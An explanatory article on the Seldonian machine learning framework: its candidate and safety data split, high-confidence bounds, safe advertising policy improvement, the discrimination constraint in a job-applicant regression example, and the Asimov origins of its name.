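# The Seldonian framework: candidate selection, safety tests and returning no solution

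## What a Seldonian algorithm is, and where the name comes from

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine learning algorithm that lets its user specify what must not happen and how large a chance of failure is acceptable. For example, a medical researcher might want software to adjust the insulin doses of a person with type 1 diabetes. The researcher specifies that a new dosing rule must not make low blood sugar more common than it is under the current rule, and accepts a 5 percent chance of getting a rule that does. The algorithm uses part of the patient's records to choose a new rule and the rest to test it. It returns the new rule if the rule passes the test; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the patient stays on the current rule.

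The idea comes from a group of computer scientists around Philip Thomas at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Emma Brunskill at Stanford. *Science* received their manuscript on 11 November 2016. The preprint *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) set out the framework in August 2017, and the group resubmitted the manuscript at the end of that month. *Science* published the article on 22 November 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019).

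The preprint has four authors and covers regression, where an algorithm predicts a number, and reinforcement learning, where it learns to make a sequence of decisions. The 2019 article adds two authors, Stephen Giguere and Yuriy Brun, and also covers classification, where an algorithm predicts a category, such as whether a student's grade average will exceed 3.0. In both versions, the authors offer the particular algorithms as illustrations and consider their main contribution to be the framework, which is a way to state, before anyone runs a learning algorithm, what it has to guarantee.

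### Learning from a sample

Mathematically, a learning algorithm is a function, a, that takes an entire training set, D, and returns a solution, θ (theta), so θ = a(D). The solution may be the slope and intercept of a line, the weights of a neural network, or a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. D is random because it depends partly on chance which patients or job applicants end up in the data, and this makes a(D) random too. A different draw of applicants would have produced a different line.

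Most machine learning algorithms aim to find the solution, among those under consideration, that scores highest on an objective. No algorithm can compute that score exactly. Suppose a line predicts the aptitude of job applicants from the quality of their résumés. Its true mean squared error is the average squared gap between prediction and aptitude over the entire population of possible applicants. The algorithm has data on perhaps 1,000 past applicants, so it estimates the true error by averaging over those. Any measure of undesirable behavior, such as how much the line favors men over women, also has a fixed true value across the whole population that an algorithm can only estimate.

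The estimate is informative only if the data resemble the population. In their regression example, Thomas and colleagues assume that data points are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every applicant comes from the same population and no applicant's data influence another's. The guarantee concerns an average over the population that supplied the data, so it no longer applies if an employer trains on ten years of local applicants and then starts recruiting abroad.

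Even good data give a misleading estimate if an algorithm uses them both to choose a solution and to evaluate it. Suppose an engineer has 100 rules for reading tumor scans, each of which misreads 10 percent of scans in the long run, and tests them all on the same 50 scans. If the rules err independently, there is about a 97 percent chance that at least one misreads no more than one scan. If the engineer then picks the rule with the best record and reports its error rate on those scans, the reported rate will be 2 percent or less, though the real rate is 10 percent. The chosen rule's record is partly luck, and a learning algorithm that compares millions of possible solutions has far more chances to find a lucky one.

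Testing the chosen rule on new scans removes the problem. On 50 scans that played no part in the choice, it will misread five on average, which matches its true error rate. Thomas and colleagues therefore split the data in two. The algorithm uses the candidate data, D1, to pick one solution and the safety data, D2, only to test that solution. They explain that the test results could be biased if the algorithm also used D2 to pick the solution.

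An unbiased estimate may still be too low by chance, especially when the sample is small. To allow for this, one can use a high-confidence upper bound, a number calculated from the sample that is at or above the true value in at least, say, 95 percent of samples. One way to calculate it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution as long as the observations are independent and stay within a known range. For m observations with range b, the bound is the sample average plus b√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), where δ (delta) is the tolerated probability that the bound is too low.

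The bound tightens as the sample grows. If a rule misreads 30 of 1,000 fresh scans, the sample error rate is 3 percent and the 95 percent bound is about 6.9 percent. If it misreads 300 of 10,000, the sample rate is the same but the bound is about 4.2 percent. A user who insists on a true error rate of at most 5 percent would get the rule with the larger sample and "No Solution Found" with the smaller one. Student's t-test, a standard tool in the sciences, gives a tighter bound of about 3.9 percent on the 1,000 scans, but it relies on the sample average following a normal distribution, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee rests on a reasonable but false assumption of this kind.

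When a test needs several bounds at once, the chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. This rule is called the union bound, or Boole's inequality. For example, if two bounds each fail at most 2.5 percent of the time, both hold at least 95 percent of the time.

### Users and designers

Thomas and colleagues use the word "user" for anyone who applies a learning algorithm to a problem. Their examples include a child with a LEGO Mindstorms kit, a businessperson fitting a line in Excel, and a researcher building part of an autonomous vehicle's controller. The designer is the person who invents the algorithm, typically a machine learning researcher. Thomas and colleagues want to change how work is divided between the user and the designer.

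At present, they argue, the user has to keep the algorithm well-behaved but has poor tools for doing so. The user can restrict the set of solutions that the algorithm searches, or add a penalty for bad behavior to the objective. If a user wants a robot controlled by a neural network never to harm a human, restricting the search would require knowing which networks are harmless, and a user can't be expected to tell that from a network's weights. Adding a penalty requires deciding how heavily to weigh harm against performance, which takes expertise or further data analysis. Even with a penalty, the algorithm may still return a poor solution that harms people, because most reinforcement learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best solution from finite data.

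In the framework, the user supplies only a function g, which is positive when a solution shows the undesirable behavior, and δ, which here is the largest acceptable probability of returning such a solution. The designer must ensure that the algorithm satisfies Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ for a whole class of possible g, without knowing which one a user will pick.

The designer must also give the user an interface for expressing g. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a web page where the framework's creators explain it to general readers, describes two. In one, the user types an equation, such as one requiring that the false negative rates for men and women differ by at most 0.1. In the other, a medical researcher looks at past traces of a patient's blood sugar and marks the ones that contain dangerously low levels. The researcher has to recognize dangerously low blood sugar but doesn't need to know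 which insulin pump settings would cause it.

The argument for this division of labor begins with the users, many of whom are experts in medicine, business or government but have little training in statistics. According to the UMass Amherst page, when a system misbehaves, people should start by asking how a better-designed algorithm would have let the user avoid the outcome, rather than what the user did wrong. The page takes the frequency of such failures as evidence that a few irresponsible users are not the root cause.

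Frequent failures do seem to point to a systematic problem, but they don't show that a new kind of algorithm would fix it. An employer who doesn't care about unfair predictions won't add a constraint against them. The proposal would most help people who know what they want to avoid but lack the statistical expertise to enforce it.

The change also has drawbacks. Thomas and colleagues expect the designer's job to be harder than under the standard approach, and their own regression algorithms need significantly more computation than ordinary least squares, the textbook method of fitting a line. The user still has to decide what counts as undesirable and how much risk is acceptable. If the user chooses the wrong definition of fairness, the guarantee will apply only to that definition.

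### What the framework does not cover

Both versions of the paper state near the start that the framework does not give machines a sense of morality or human-like values, and that it does not address undesirable behavior the user never considered. For example, an employer who limits the difference in prediction errors between men and women gets no assurance about older and younger applicants, because the algorithm checks only for the harms the user has defined.

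The framework also does not promise certainty. In the preprint, Thomas and colleagues state that it is in general impossible to guarantee that undesirable behavior will never occur when people use machine learning. An algorithm that had to be certain could hardly ever return a solution, since no finite sample rules out every unlucky possibility. The framework therefore uses δ to limit the probability of returning a solution with the undesirable behavior. With δ at 5 percent, up to one data set in twenty may lead the algorithm to return such a solution, and a user with one of those data sets has no way of knowing it.

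For simplicity, the paper also covers only the batch setting, in which the algorithm has all of its data from the start. Data that arrive over time would need a different treatment.

### Hari Seldon and the Three Laws

Hari Seldon is a mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, published in the magazine *Astounding* between 1942 and 1950 and later as three books. He lives in the last days of a Galactic Empire and foresees its collapse, followed by a dark age of 30,000 years. The collapse cannot be stopped, but Seldon draws up a plan to shorten the dark age to a thousand years.

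He does this with psychohistory, an imaginary science. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Psychohistory*, its premise is that purely statistical methods can predict how large groups of people behave, and therefore the course of history. Looper's *What Is Psychohistory In Apple TV+'s Foundation?* quotes a definition from the stories that requires a group large enough for "valid statistical treatment". The people must also be unaware of the analysis, so that their reactions remain random. The method cannot predict the actions of a single exceptional person, and in the original trilogy a mutant called the Mule, who can control other people's emotions, upsets Seldon's plan.

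The Three Laws of Robotics come from a different group of Asimov's stories, and Seldon did not write them. Under the First Law, a robot must not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless obedience would break the First, and the Third requires it to preserve itself unless that would break either of the others. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, Asimov first stated all three in "Runaround" (*Astounding*, March 1942), after introducing the First Law alone in "Liar!" the year before. Asimov credited his editor, John W. Campbell, with formulating them, though Campbell felt they were already implicit in Asimov's earlier robot stories.

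Thomas and colleagues call the search for the most useful algorithm that satisfies the user's constraints a Seldonian optimization problem, after Asimov's character Seldon. They give two reasons for the name, worded slightly differently in the preprint and the 2019 supplement. In the preprint, they write that Seldon lives in a universe where Asimov's "three (non-probabilistic) laws of robotics" failed to control behavior adequately, and that he solved a machine learning problem that would likely have needed "some form of probabilistic constraints". In the supplement, they drop the words "some form of" and write that the laws failed "due to their non-probabilistic requirements", so a description that was in brackets in the preprint is now given as the cause of the failure.

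Asimov's fiction only partly supports this causal claim. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read the stories as a thought experiment about controlling machines, and found that a robot in them often cannot act without some risk to a human. To be useful, it has to judge how much risk is tolerable. A flat ban on injury is little help when, as in Asimov's first robot story, a robot called Robbie knocks the breath out of a girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor.

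Many of the plots, however, depend on other weaknesses, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction identifies as quibbles over definitions, such as what counts as human, and conflicts between modified versions of the laws. In "Runaround", the builders of an expensive robot have strengthened its Third Law. A casually worded order sends it toward danger, and it circles at the distance where the order and its drive to preserve itself balance. Tolerating some probability of failure would probably not have freed it. A law with a tolerated failure rate would also need a definition of "human", just as a Seldonian algorithm needs its user to supply g.

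The phrase about Seldon's universe is a smaller problem, because the early *Foundation* stories and the robot stories did not share a setting until Asimov joined them in novels of the 1980s.

The comparison with Seldon's own work is easier to accept. Psychohistory uses statistics to draw probabilistic conclusions about a population. The authors describe this in modern terms as a "machine learning problem", and they are right to qualify the description with "likely", since the stories never spell out the mathematics.

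The name has caused some confusion. Stanford News's announcement of the *Science* article explains the name in an ambiguous sentence, which could lead a reader to think that Seldon proclaimed the Three Laws. According to the same announcement, Thomas acknowledged that the field was still far from being able to guarantee the laws.

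## Advertising policies: testing before deployment, before the framework had a name

Two years before the word "Seldonian" appeared, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presented an algorithm that already worked this way. One of its test cases was a company whose website uses a policy to choose advertisements. A learning algorithm can use the site's records to propose a new policy, but if the new policy is worse, the company loses clicks and perhaps customers. The researchers wanted to test the new policy before using it on any visitor, with only records from the old one.

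### Visitors, histories and returns

According to Philip Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), researchers at Adobe used data from a Fortune 20 company's website to train a simulator of its visitors. Ten numbers describe each visitor. A policy takes those numbers and gives the probability of showing an advertisement from each of two groups. The visitor then clicks or doesn't, and the ten numbers change.

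The record of one visitor's features, advertisements and clicks is a history, which the 2015 papers call a trajectory. In the simulator, it covers at most ten visits because few people came back more often. Each click earns a reward of 1, and the return is the total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A visitor who clicks twice in ten visits gives a return of 0.2. The policy's expected return, ρ (rho), is the average return over all possible visitors. A policy that picks between the two groups at random gets a click on only 0.27 percent of visits. Most histories contain no clicks, which makes it hard to tell a good policy from a slightly worse one.

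The return covers the whole history because an advertisement can affect whether a visitor comes back. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh illustrate this in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees* with a car maker's website. One policy offers a discount immediately, and visitors either take it or leave for good. Another starts with a finance offer and a service deal, so visitors return several times before they see the discount. In their example, the first policy earns one click for every two visits, or half a click per visitor. The second earns 6 clicks in 17 visits from four people, or 1.5 clicks per visitor. A company that counted clicks per visit would choose the first policy, even though the second earns more clicks from each visitor.

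### Estimating a new policy from old records

The company has records of how visitors behaved under the old policy and wants to know how they would behave under the new one. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, estimates this by giving more weight to histories that the new policy would have produced more often than the old one.

Suppose each visitor comes once and sees advertisement A or B. Visitors click on A 5 percent of the time and on B 10 percent of the time, though the company doesn't know this. The old policy mostly shows A and the new one would mostly show B. With 1,000 visitors, the records would look like this on average:

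| Ad | Old policy | New policy | Weight (new ÷ old) | Views | Clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 800 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 20% | 80% | 4 | 200 | 20 | 80 |

Each click's weight is the probability that the new policy shows the clicked advertisement, divided by the probability that the old policy shows it. The weighted clicks total 90, and dividing by the 1,000 visitors gives an estimated click rate of 9 percent for the new policy. This matches its true click rate, which is 0.2 × 5 percent plus 0.8 × 10 percent. The old policy's rate is 6 percent.

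Real samples vary, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples. The old policy shows B a quarter as often as the new one would, so counting each click on B four times corrects for the difference. This works only if the old policy sometimes shows every advertisement that the new one might. If it never showed B, the records would contain nothing about B. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), a companion paper, proves that when advertisements are missing in this way, the average estimate can be too low but never too high. A company might therefore miss an improvement, but a lower bound based on the estimate stays valid.

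The estimates can vary widely because a few heavily weighted clicks can change them a lot. If five more of the 200 people who saw B had clicked, the estimate would have been 11 percent instead of 9. Five more clicks on A would have raised it only to about 9.1 percent.

Longer histories make this much worse, because the weights of successive visits multiply. Over ten visits, the old policy most often shows A eight times and B twice, and such a history has a weight of 1/4,096. A history with B on all ten visits has a weight of more than a million, but only about one in ten million visitors has such a history. An estimate from a few thousand histories will therefore usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

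Thomas and colleagues found the same pattern in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Across 100,000 histories, the weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest observed return was about 316, while the largest possible was more than a billion.

### Putting a floor under the estimate

To approve a new policy, the company needs a lower bound on its expected return, but the usual bounds are very loose with such extreme values. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts an amount proportional to the range of the observations from the sample mean. On the Mountain Car data, it gave a 95 percent lower bound of −5,831,000 on a quantity that cannot be negative.

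The companion paper's solution is to cap the weighted returns, replacing any value above a threshold c with c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. If every history has the same cap, the bound for n histories is

capped sample average − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the capped values. A high cap makes the last term large, while a low one throws away too much of the average. The method uses a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound, because the formula is valid only if c doesn't depend on the data it is applied to. For Mountain Car the best cap was around 100, and the bound came to 0.154, close to the sample average of 0.191.

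Thomas and colleagues also tried two approximate bounds that need less data, Student's t-test and a form of the bootstrap, which redraws samples from the data 2,000 times to see how much the average moves. They compared both with the capped bound on artificial data with a long upper tail. Each bound was supposed to be too high at most 5 percent of the time. The capped bound was never too high in 100,000 trials, so it was more cautious than it needed to be. The t-test's error rate began below 5 percent and approached it as the sample grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5 percent. The paper calls an algorithm "safe" if it uses the capped bound and "semi-safe" if it uses either of the others. These terms correspond to the later "Seldonian" and "quasi-Seldonian".

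### What the algorithm guarantees

The user chooses a performance level, ρ−, and a probability, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns either a policy whose expected return is at least ρ− or "No Solution Found". A company that only wants to avoid losing clicks can set ρ− to the performance of its current policy. If switching is expensive, it can set ρ− higher.

With δ at 5 percent, a company that receives a new policy can't conclude from the guarantee that this policy has a 95 percent chance of being good enough. Thomas describes an algorithm that returns "No Solution Found" for 95 percent of data sets and some policy for the other 5 percent. If the user has set ρ− higher than any policy can reach, every policy this algorithm returns will fall short, yet the algorithm still satisfies the guarantee. In the dissertation, Thomas renamed the method "safe policy improvement"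 because "high confidence policy improvement" wrongly implied that an improvement was likely.

### How the algorithm finds and tests a policy

The algorithm puts a fifth of the histories into the candidate data, D1, which it uses to search for a candidate policy, and the rest into the safety data, D2.

For each policy it considers, the algorithm predicts the policy's performance and the lower bound the safety test will give, accounting for the number of histories in D2. If the predicted bound is at least ρ−, the policy's score is its predicted performance. If not, its score is the predicted bound, which steers the search toward policies that are more likely to pass. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimizer, searches for the policy with the highest score. The performance prediction uses a variant of importance sampling that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of histories, which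 makes it steadier but slightly biased. The bias doesn't affect the guarantee because the safety test doesn't use the prediction.

With few histories, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on D1 but fail on D2. An optional step counters this by limiting how far the candidate can move from the initial policy. If the limit is 50 percent and the initial policy shows an advertisement with probability 0.4, the candidate must show it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm sets the limit by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on one portion of D1 and checking the result on another.

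The algorithm returns the candidate if its lower bound, computed on D2, is at least ρ−, and "No Solution Found" otherwise. Thomas also tried a simpler version that chose the policy with the highest lower bound on all the data and then tested it on the same data. In preliminary experiments, this version's error rate was significantly too high.

A company could also repeat the process, using each approved policy to gather more data. Thomas and colleagues call this version Daedalus. Each round has at most a δ chance of approving a bad policy, so the risk can add up. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* gives the limit on this risk over k rounds as 2δ, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects it to kδ. With δ at 5 percent, the corrected limit reaches 100 percent after 20 rounds, at which point it no longer provides any guarantee.

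### Experiments

The experiments tested the algorithms on a four-by-four grid that an agent has to cross, on Mountain Car, and on simulated advertising. δ was 5 percent, and ρ− was the estimated performance of the initial policy.

On Mountain Car, the algorithm with the capped bound never changed the policy with only 50 histories. It found improvements with 900, or with 400 when it limited how far the candidate could move. The bootstrap version could improve the policy with as few as 50. With 5,000 histories, all three versions reached an optimal policy. With 200 histories and an approximate bound, a single run reached an average return of about 0.6, while repeating the process led to returns between 0.7 and 0.86, because better policies produce more informative data.

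The repeated version approved no bad policies on the grid or in advertising, and its error rate on Mountain Car was below 0.6 percent. The advertising result is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only ten trials. An algorithm that approved a bad policy in 5 percent of trials would still make no errors in ten trials about 60 percent of the time. The experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps old safety data for later tests. Those data may have influenced which policy the algorithm tests next, so the formal guarantee holds only until the policy first changes. The authors accepted this because they expected the effect to be small and the gain in data to be large.

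In the dissertation's simulator, the current advertising policy had a click rate of 0.432 percent. Thomas took a new policy from an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and used 100,000 histories to compute a 95 percent lower bound of 0.447 percent on its click rate, which would justify switching to it. To check the bound, he ran the new policy in the simulator for two million histories, and its click rate was about 0.496 percent.

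The amount of data needed varies greatly. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* plots its advertising results for up to 3,000 histories, a range chosen to cover what the capped bound required. In the companion paper, Thomas and colleagues used a simulator based on another company's data, with up to 20 visits per person. They needed two million histories to show that a new policy beat the old one, when the true click rates were about 0.43 and 0.38 percent. That is roughly a week's traffic for a site with several hundred thousand visitors a day, but a small business might never collect that much.

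### Drawbacks, and what was still missing

Thomas and colleagues name heavy computation and a greater need for data as the algorithms' main drawbacks. Each search covers a large space of policies, and cross-validation repeats the search many times. In the dissertation's advertising experiments, Thomas didn't run the cross-validated versions on more than 30,000 histories because they took too long. The algorithms also tend to need more data than ordinary reinforcement learning before they change a policy, though far less than earlier methods with comparable guarantees. On the grid problem, one of those methods, conservative policy iteration, would have needed more histories than the plots covered to change the policy even once, though its inventors had not meant it for practical use in this form. Thomas adds that the algorithms still could not handle problems with very long histories or new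 policies very unlike the old one.

The guarantee also assumes that visitors will keep behaving as they did when the company collected its data, which is doubtful in advertising. According to the 2015 paper, the guarantee is only approximate if their behavior changes, and companies often retrain their advertising policies daily for this reason. In *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017) called the assumption "typically false, particularly for digital marketing". The experiments could not reveal this problem because the simulated visitors' behavior did not change over time.

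In the supplement to the 2019 *Science* article, Thomas and colleagues describe the advertising work as a stepping stone with two limitations. First, the user could set only one constraint, a minimum expected return ρ−. In the later notation, g was always ρ− minus the policy's expected return. A company could require a new policy to earn at least as many clicks as the old one, but could not also require it to show job advertisements equally often to men and women. Second, the work covered only reinforcement learning. They write that they had not yet noticed that such constraints could matter in other branches of machine learning, for example when predicting how well a job applicant will perform.

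## Job applicants: how the constraint and the guarantee are stated

Thomas and colleagues needed a general way to write down what an algorithm must guarantee, so that users could set their own requirements in any branch of machine learning. They explain it using an invented employer who fits a straight line to data on past job applicants. Because they also invented the population of applicants, they can work out the true behavior of every possible line by hand, which no real employer could do.

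### An unfair line from unbiased data

The applicants belong to two equally large groups, A and B, such as women and men. Each applicant has an aptitude, Y, and a résumé score, X. In both groups aptitude follows a normal distribution with variance 1, but the mean is 1 in group A and −1 in group B. The résumé score is the aptitude plus normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The employer knows the score, aptitude and group of 1,000 past applicants and wants to predict the aptitude of new ones from their scores alone, since résumés don't usually state a person's group. A solution θ is a line, ŷ = θ₁X + θ₂, where ŷ is the predicted aptitude.

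Thomas and colleagues call a line discriminatory if its predictions are, on average, too high for one group and too low for the other. They measure this with the discrimination statistic:

d(θ) = E[ŷ − Y | group A] − E[ŷ − Y | group B]

Each E is an average over all possible applicants in that group, so d is the difference between the groups' average prediction errors. A line may predict higher aptitudes for group A without counting as unfair, because people in group A do have higher aptitudes on average. The full definition, unlike this example, also lets the user weigh errors unequally, for instance by treating an underprediction as worse than an overprediction of the same size.

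Least squares finds the line with the smallest mean squared error on the data. With unlimited data, its slope would be the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Y has variance 2, of which 1 comes from the spread within each group and 1 from the group means lying one point above and below the overall mean of 0. The noise adds 1, so X has variance 3. Because the noise is unrelated to aptitude, the covariance of X and Y equals the variance of Y, which is 2. The slope is therefore 2/3, and the intercept is 0 because X and Y both average 0.

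Applicants in group A have an average score of 1, so the line predicts 2/3 for them on average, but their true average is 1. For group B it predicts −2/3 on average, but their true average is −1. The average errors are −1/3 and +1/3, so d is −2/3. More data wouldn't help, because unlimited data would give the same line. When Thomas and colleagues generated 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants and fitted a line to each, the average value of d was −0.67.

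The unfairness comes from minimizing squared error. A high résumé score is partly luck, so the most accurate line pulls every prediction toward the overall average. A person with aptitude y gets a prediction of 2y/3 on average, which is too low for able applicants and too high for weak ones. More of the able applicants are in group A, so the line underestimates that group on average.

Thomas and colleagues use the example to show how easily a user could blame the wrong thing. The two groups are the same size, the records are accurate, and the line never uses an applicant's group. They also rule out the restriction to straight lines as the cause, because they say no other function of the score predicts aptitude more accurately than 2X/3. That is slightly wrong, because combining two normal groups with different means doesn't produce a normal population. The most accurate predictor is the curve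 x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2). But their conclusion still holds, because d for this curve is still about −0.65.

Fitting a separate line to each group would remove the problem here. The lines would be (X + 1)/2 for group A and (X − 1)/2 for group B, each with an average error of 0. But the employer would need to know each new applicant's group and have enough data on both groups. In a different invented population, with data on only five people from each group, separate lines gave an average d of 0.42.

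### From a wish to a constraint function

Suppose the employer decides that the average errors for the two groups may differ by at most ε (epsilon). The constraint function is then

g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε,

which is positive when the difference is too large. With ε = 0.1, the limit is a tenth of a point on an aptitude scale that runs from about −3 to 3.

For any line in this population, the average prediction is θ₁ + θ₂ in group A and −θ₁ + θ₂ in group B. The intercept cancels out of the difference, which leaves d(θ) = 2(θ₁ − 1). Here are four lines with an intercept of 0:

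| Slope | Average prediction, A and B | d(θ) | g(θ) for ε = 0.1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | −2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 and −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 and −0.95 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 and −1 | 0 | −0.1 | 1 |

The acceptable lines are those with slopes between 0.95 and 1.05. The most accurate of them has a slope of 0.95 and a mean squared error about 36 percent higher than that of the least squares line.

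A real employer can't draw up this table, because every entry depends on the whole population of applicants. But to write down g, the employer only has to know what the formula means, not its value for any particular line. The algorithm has to make inferences about that value from the data.

A model can also satisfy a constraint on average while systematically failing in certain regions of its inputs, as Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Everywhere Learning*. In the employer's case, a line could have a d of 0 and still underpredict for older women and overpredict for younger ones by the same amount.

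### The designer's problem

In standard machine learning, the designer states a goal for the algorithm: find the solution θ, in a set Θ of possible solutions, that maximizes an objective f(θ). Thomas and colleagues instead state a goal for the designer: find the most useful algorithm that satisfies every behavioral constraint. Written out in full, this Seldonian optimization problem is

arg max over a ∈ 𝒜 of f(a), subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i from 1 to n

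The symbols have the following meanings:

- 𝒜 is the set of algorithms the designer considers, and a is one of them.
- D is the training set, including any random numbers the algorithm uses, and a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns, here a line.
- f(a) measures how useful the algorithm is. For the employer, it is the mean squared error to expect from the returned line, with a minus sign so that higher is better.
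- n is the number of behavioral constraints, which can be zero.
- gᵢ and δᵢ are the constraint function and the tolerated probability of the i-th constraint.

The designer chooses f, 𝒜, the contents of D and the class of constraint functions the algorithm can handle. The user then picks particular functions from that class and a δ for each, and sometimes the objective or the set of solutions.

The search is over algorithms, not over the lines they return. UMass's online tutorial on the framework stresses that only an algorithm can satisfy the constraint, never a single solution. Least squares is one candidate in 𝒜. With 1,000 applicants, its slope stays within a few hundredths of 2/3, far below 0.95, so g is positive for practically every training set and the constraint rules out least squares.

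Another algorithm might ignore the data and always return the line with slope 1. That line would satisfy the constraint in this population but could be badly unfair in another. A designer who wants a regression algorithm for general use has to meet the constraint without knowing which population the data will come from. The algorithm therefore has to use the data to check its own output, usually with a safety test.

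Finding the best algorithm in 𝒜 is usually intractable, so Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints, even if a more useful one exists. Many designs can qualify. UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* calls it a common misconception that the version with candidate selection and a safety test is "the" Seldonian algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) contains a theorem that guarantees the same inequality for an algorithm that trains language models.

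### Two simpler formulations that fail

Searching over algorithms is an unusual way to pose a learning problem. Thomas and colleagues first consider and reject two simpler ways, both of which search over solutions instead. Let S be the set of safe solutions, which for the employer are the lines with slopes between 0.95 and 1.05.

One formulation is to find the best θ such that Pr(θ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ, but nothing in this expression is random. Each line is either in S or not (slope 0.97 is, slope 0.9 isn't), so the probability is always 1 or 0. For any δ below 1, the requirement therefore means choosing a line from S, but the contents of S are unknown to the user and unavailable to the algorithm.

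The other formulation replaces the probability with a belief based on the data. The algorithm chooses the best θ for which its measured confidence that θ is in S is at least 1 − δ. This can be computed, but the set of permitted solutions changes with every training set. Thomas and colleagues take that as a sign that the formulation doesn't capture the designer's goal, which isn't random. More seriously, they object that an algorithm can satisfy this requirement and still return unsafe solutions most of the time. When the measure of belief comes from a statistical bound, the probability of an unsafe result can be as high as min{1, δ|Θ|}, where |Θ| is the number of possible solutions.

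Suppose the employer considers 20 lines, all of them unfair, with δ at 5 percent. For each line, the algorithm calculates a 95 percent upper bound on g and permits the line if the bound is zero or less. Each line then has up to a 5 percent chance of being permitted because the sample happens to make it look fair. If that chance is exactly 5 percent and independent for each line, the algorithm permits at least one unfair line in 64 percent of training sets. If no two lines are ever permitted together, the chances add up to 100 percent, so the algorithm permits one unfair line in every training set. With five lines, the figures are 23 and 25 percent.

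Adding some fair lines to the list wouldn't necessarily help. The algorithm picks the permitted line with the best objective, and in this population unfair lines with slopes between 2/3 and 0.95 are more accurate than any fair one. If one of these unfair lines is wrongly permitted, the algorithm tends to pick it.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for AI agents. If an agent estimates the risk of every candidate policy and chooses the most aggressively optimized one that looks safe, it favors policies whose risk it has underestimated.

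The figure min{1, δ|Θ|} is a worst case. There are infinitely many lines, but two with almost the same slope will nearly always pass or fail together, so the true probability may be well below 100 percent. Holding each line to a stricter level of 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 percent would also repair the 20-line example. The objection doesn't apply if the algorithm starts from a correct prior distribution over possible populations and updates it by Bayes' rule. A stated confidence of 95 percent would then be right at least 95 percent of the time on average over that prior, however the algorithm chose the line. But someone would have to supply the prior, and the framework is meant to spare the user from needing that kind of knowledge. Thomas and colleagues mention a Bayesian version only as a possible extension.

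The Seldonian constraint avoids the problem by applying to a(D), the one solution the algorithm returns. If the algorithm compares a million lines before it returns a(D), any luck in that comparison counts toward its δ.

### What δ means

Suppose 10,000 employers each have records on 1,000 applicants of their own, all drawn from the same population, and each runs the same Seldonian algorithm with ε = 0.1 and δ = 5 percent. At most about 500 of them will get a line with |d| above 0.1. The rest will get an acceptable line or "No Solution Found". If they used least squares instead, practically all 10,000 would get an unacceptable line.

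The randomness in the guarantee comes only from the training set, which makes the returned line and its value g(a(D)) random. The function g is fixed, so any given line always has the same value. In this population, a line with slope 0.9 has g = 0.1. A line that an employer has already received either meets the limit or doesn't. As with the advertising policies, the guarantee doesn't mean that when the algorithm returns a line, that line has a 95 percent chance of being acceptable.

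δ also doesn't limit how bad a failure can be. Among the 500 unlucky employers, some might have a line with |d| = 0.11 and others a line with |d| = 0.67. An employer who considers 0.67 much worse than 0.11 could add a second constraint with a larger ε and a smaller δ.

Across the possible training sets, δ limits how often the algorithm returns a solution that violates the constraint. The constraint limits the rate of harm when a solution is in use. Thomas and colleagues separate the two with a neural network that classifies tumors as benign or malignant. The user defines g so that g(θ) ≤ 0 if and only if the network's probability of a false negative (calling a malignant tumor benign) is at most 0.1 percent for future patients. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each train such a network on their own data, with δ at 5 percent. Up to about 50 may get a network that exceeds the 0.1 percent limit. At the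 others, any network the algorithm returns meets the limit, but it can still miss as many as one malignant tumor in 1,000.

A limit on expected risk combines the rate of harm and the chance of exceeding that rate into one number. The method of Prinster and colleagues keeps the expected loss, averaged over both the calibration data and the new case, at or below a number α that the user chooses. If α is 5 percent, a method could meet the limit by always producing a policy that causes harm in 5 percent of cases, or by producing a harmless policy from 95 percent of data sets and a policy that always causes harm from the other 5 percent. A Seldonian user can distinguish these two situations by setting the acceptable rate of harm in g and the acceptable chance of exceeding it in δ.

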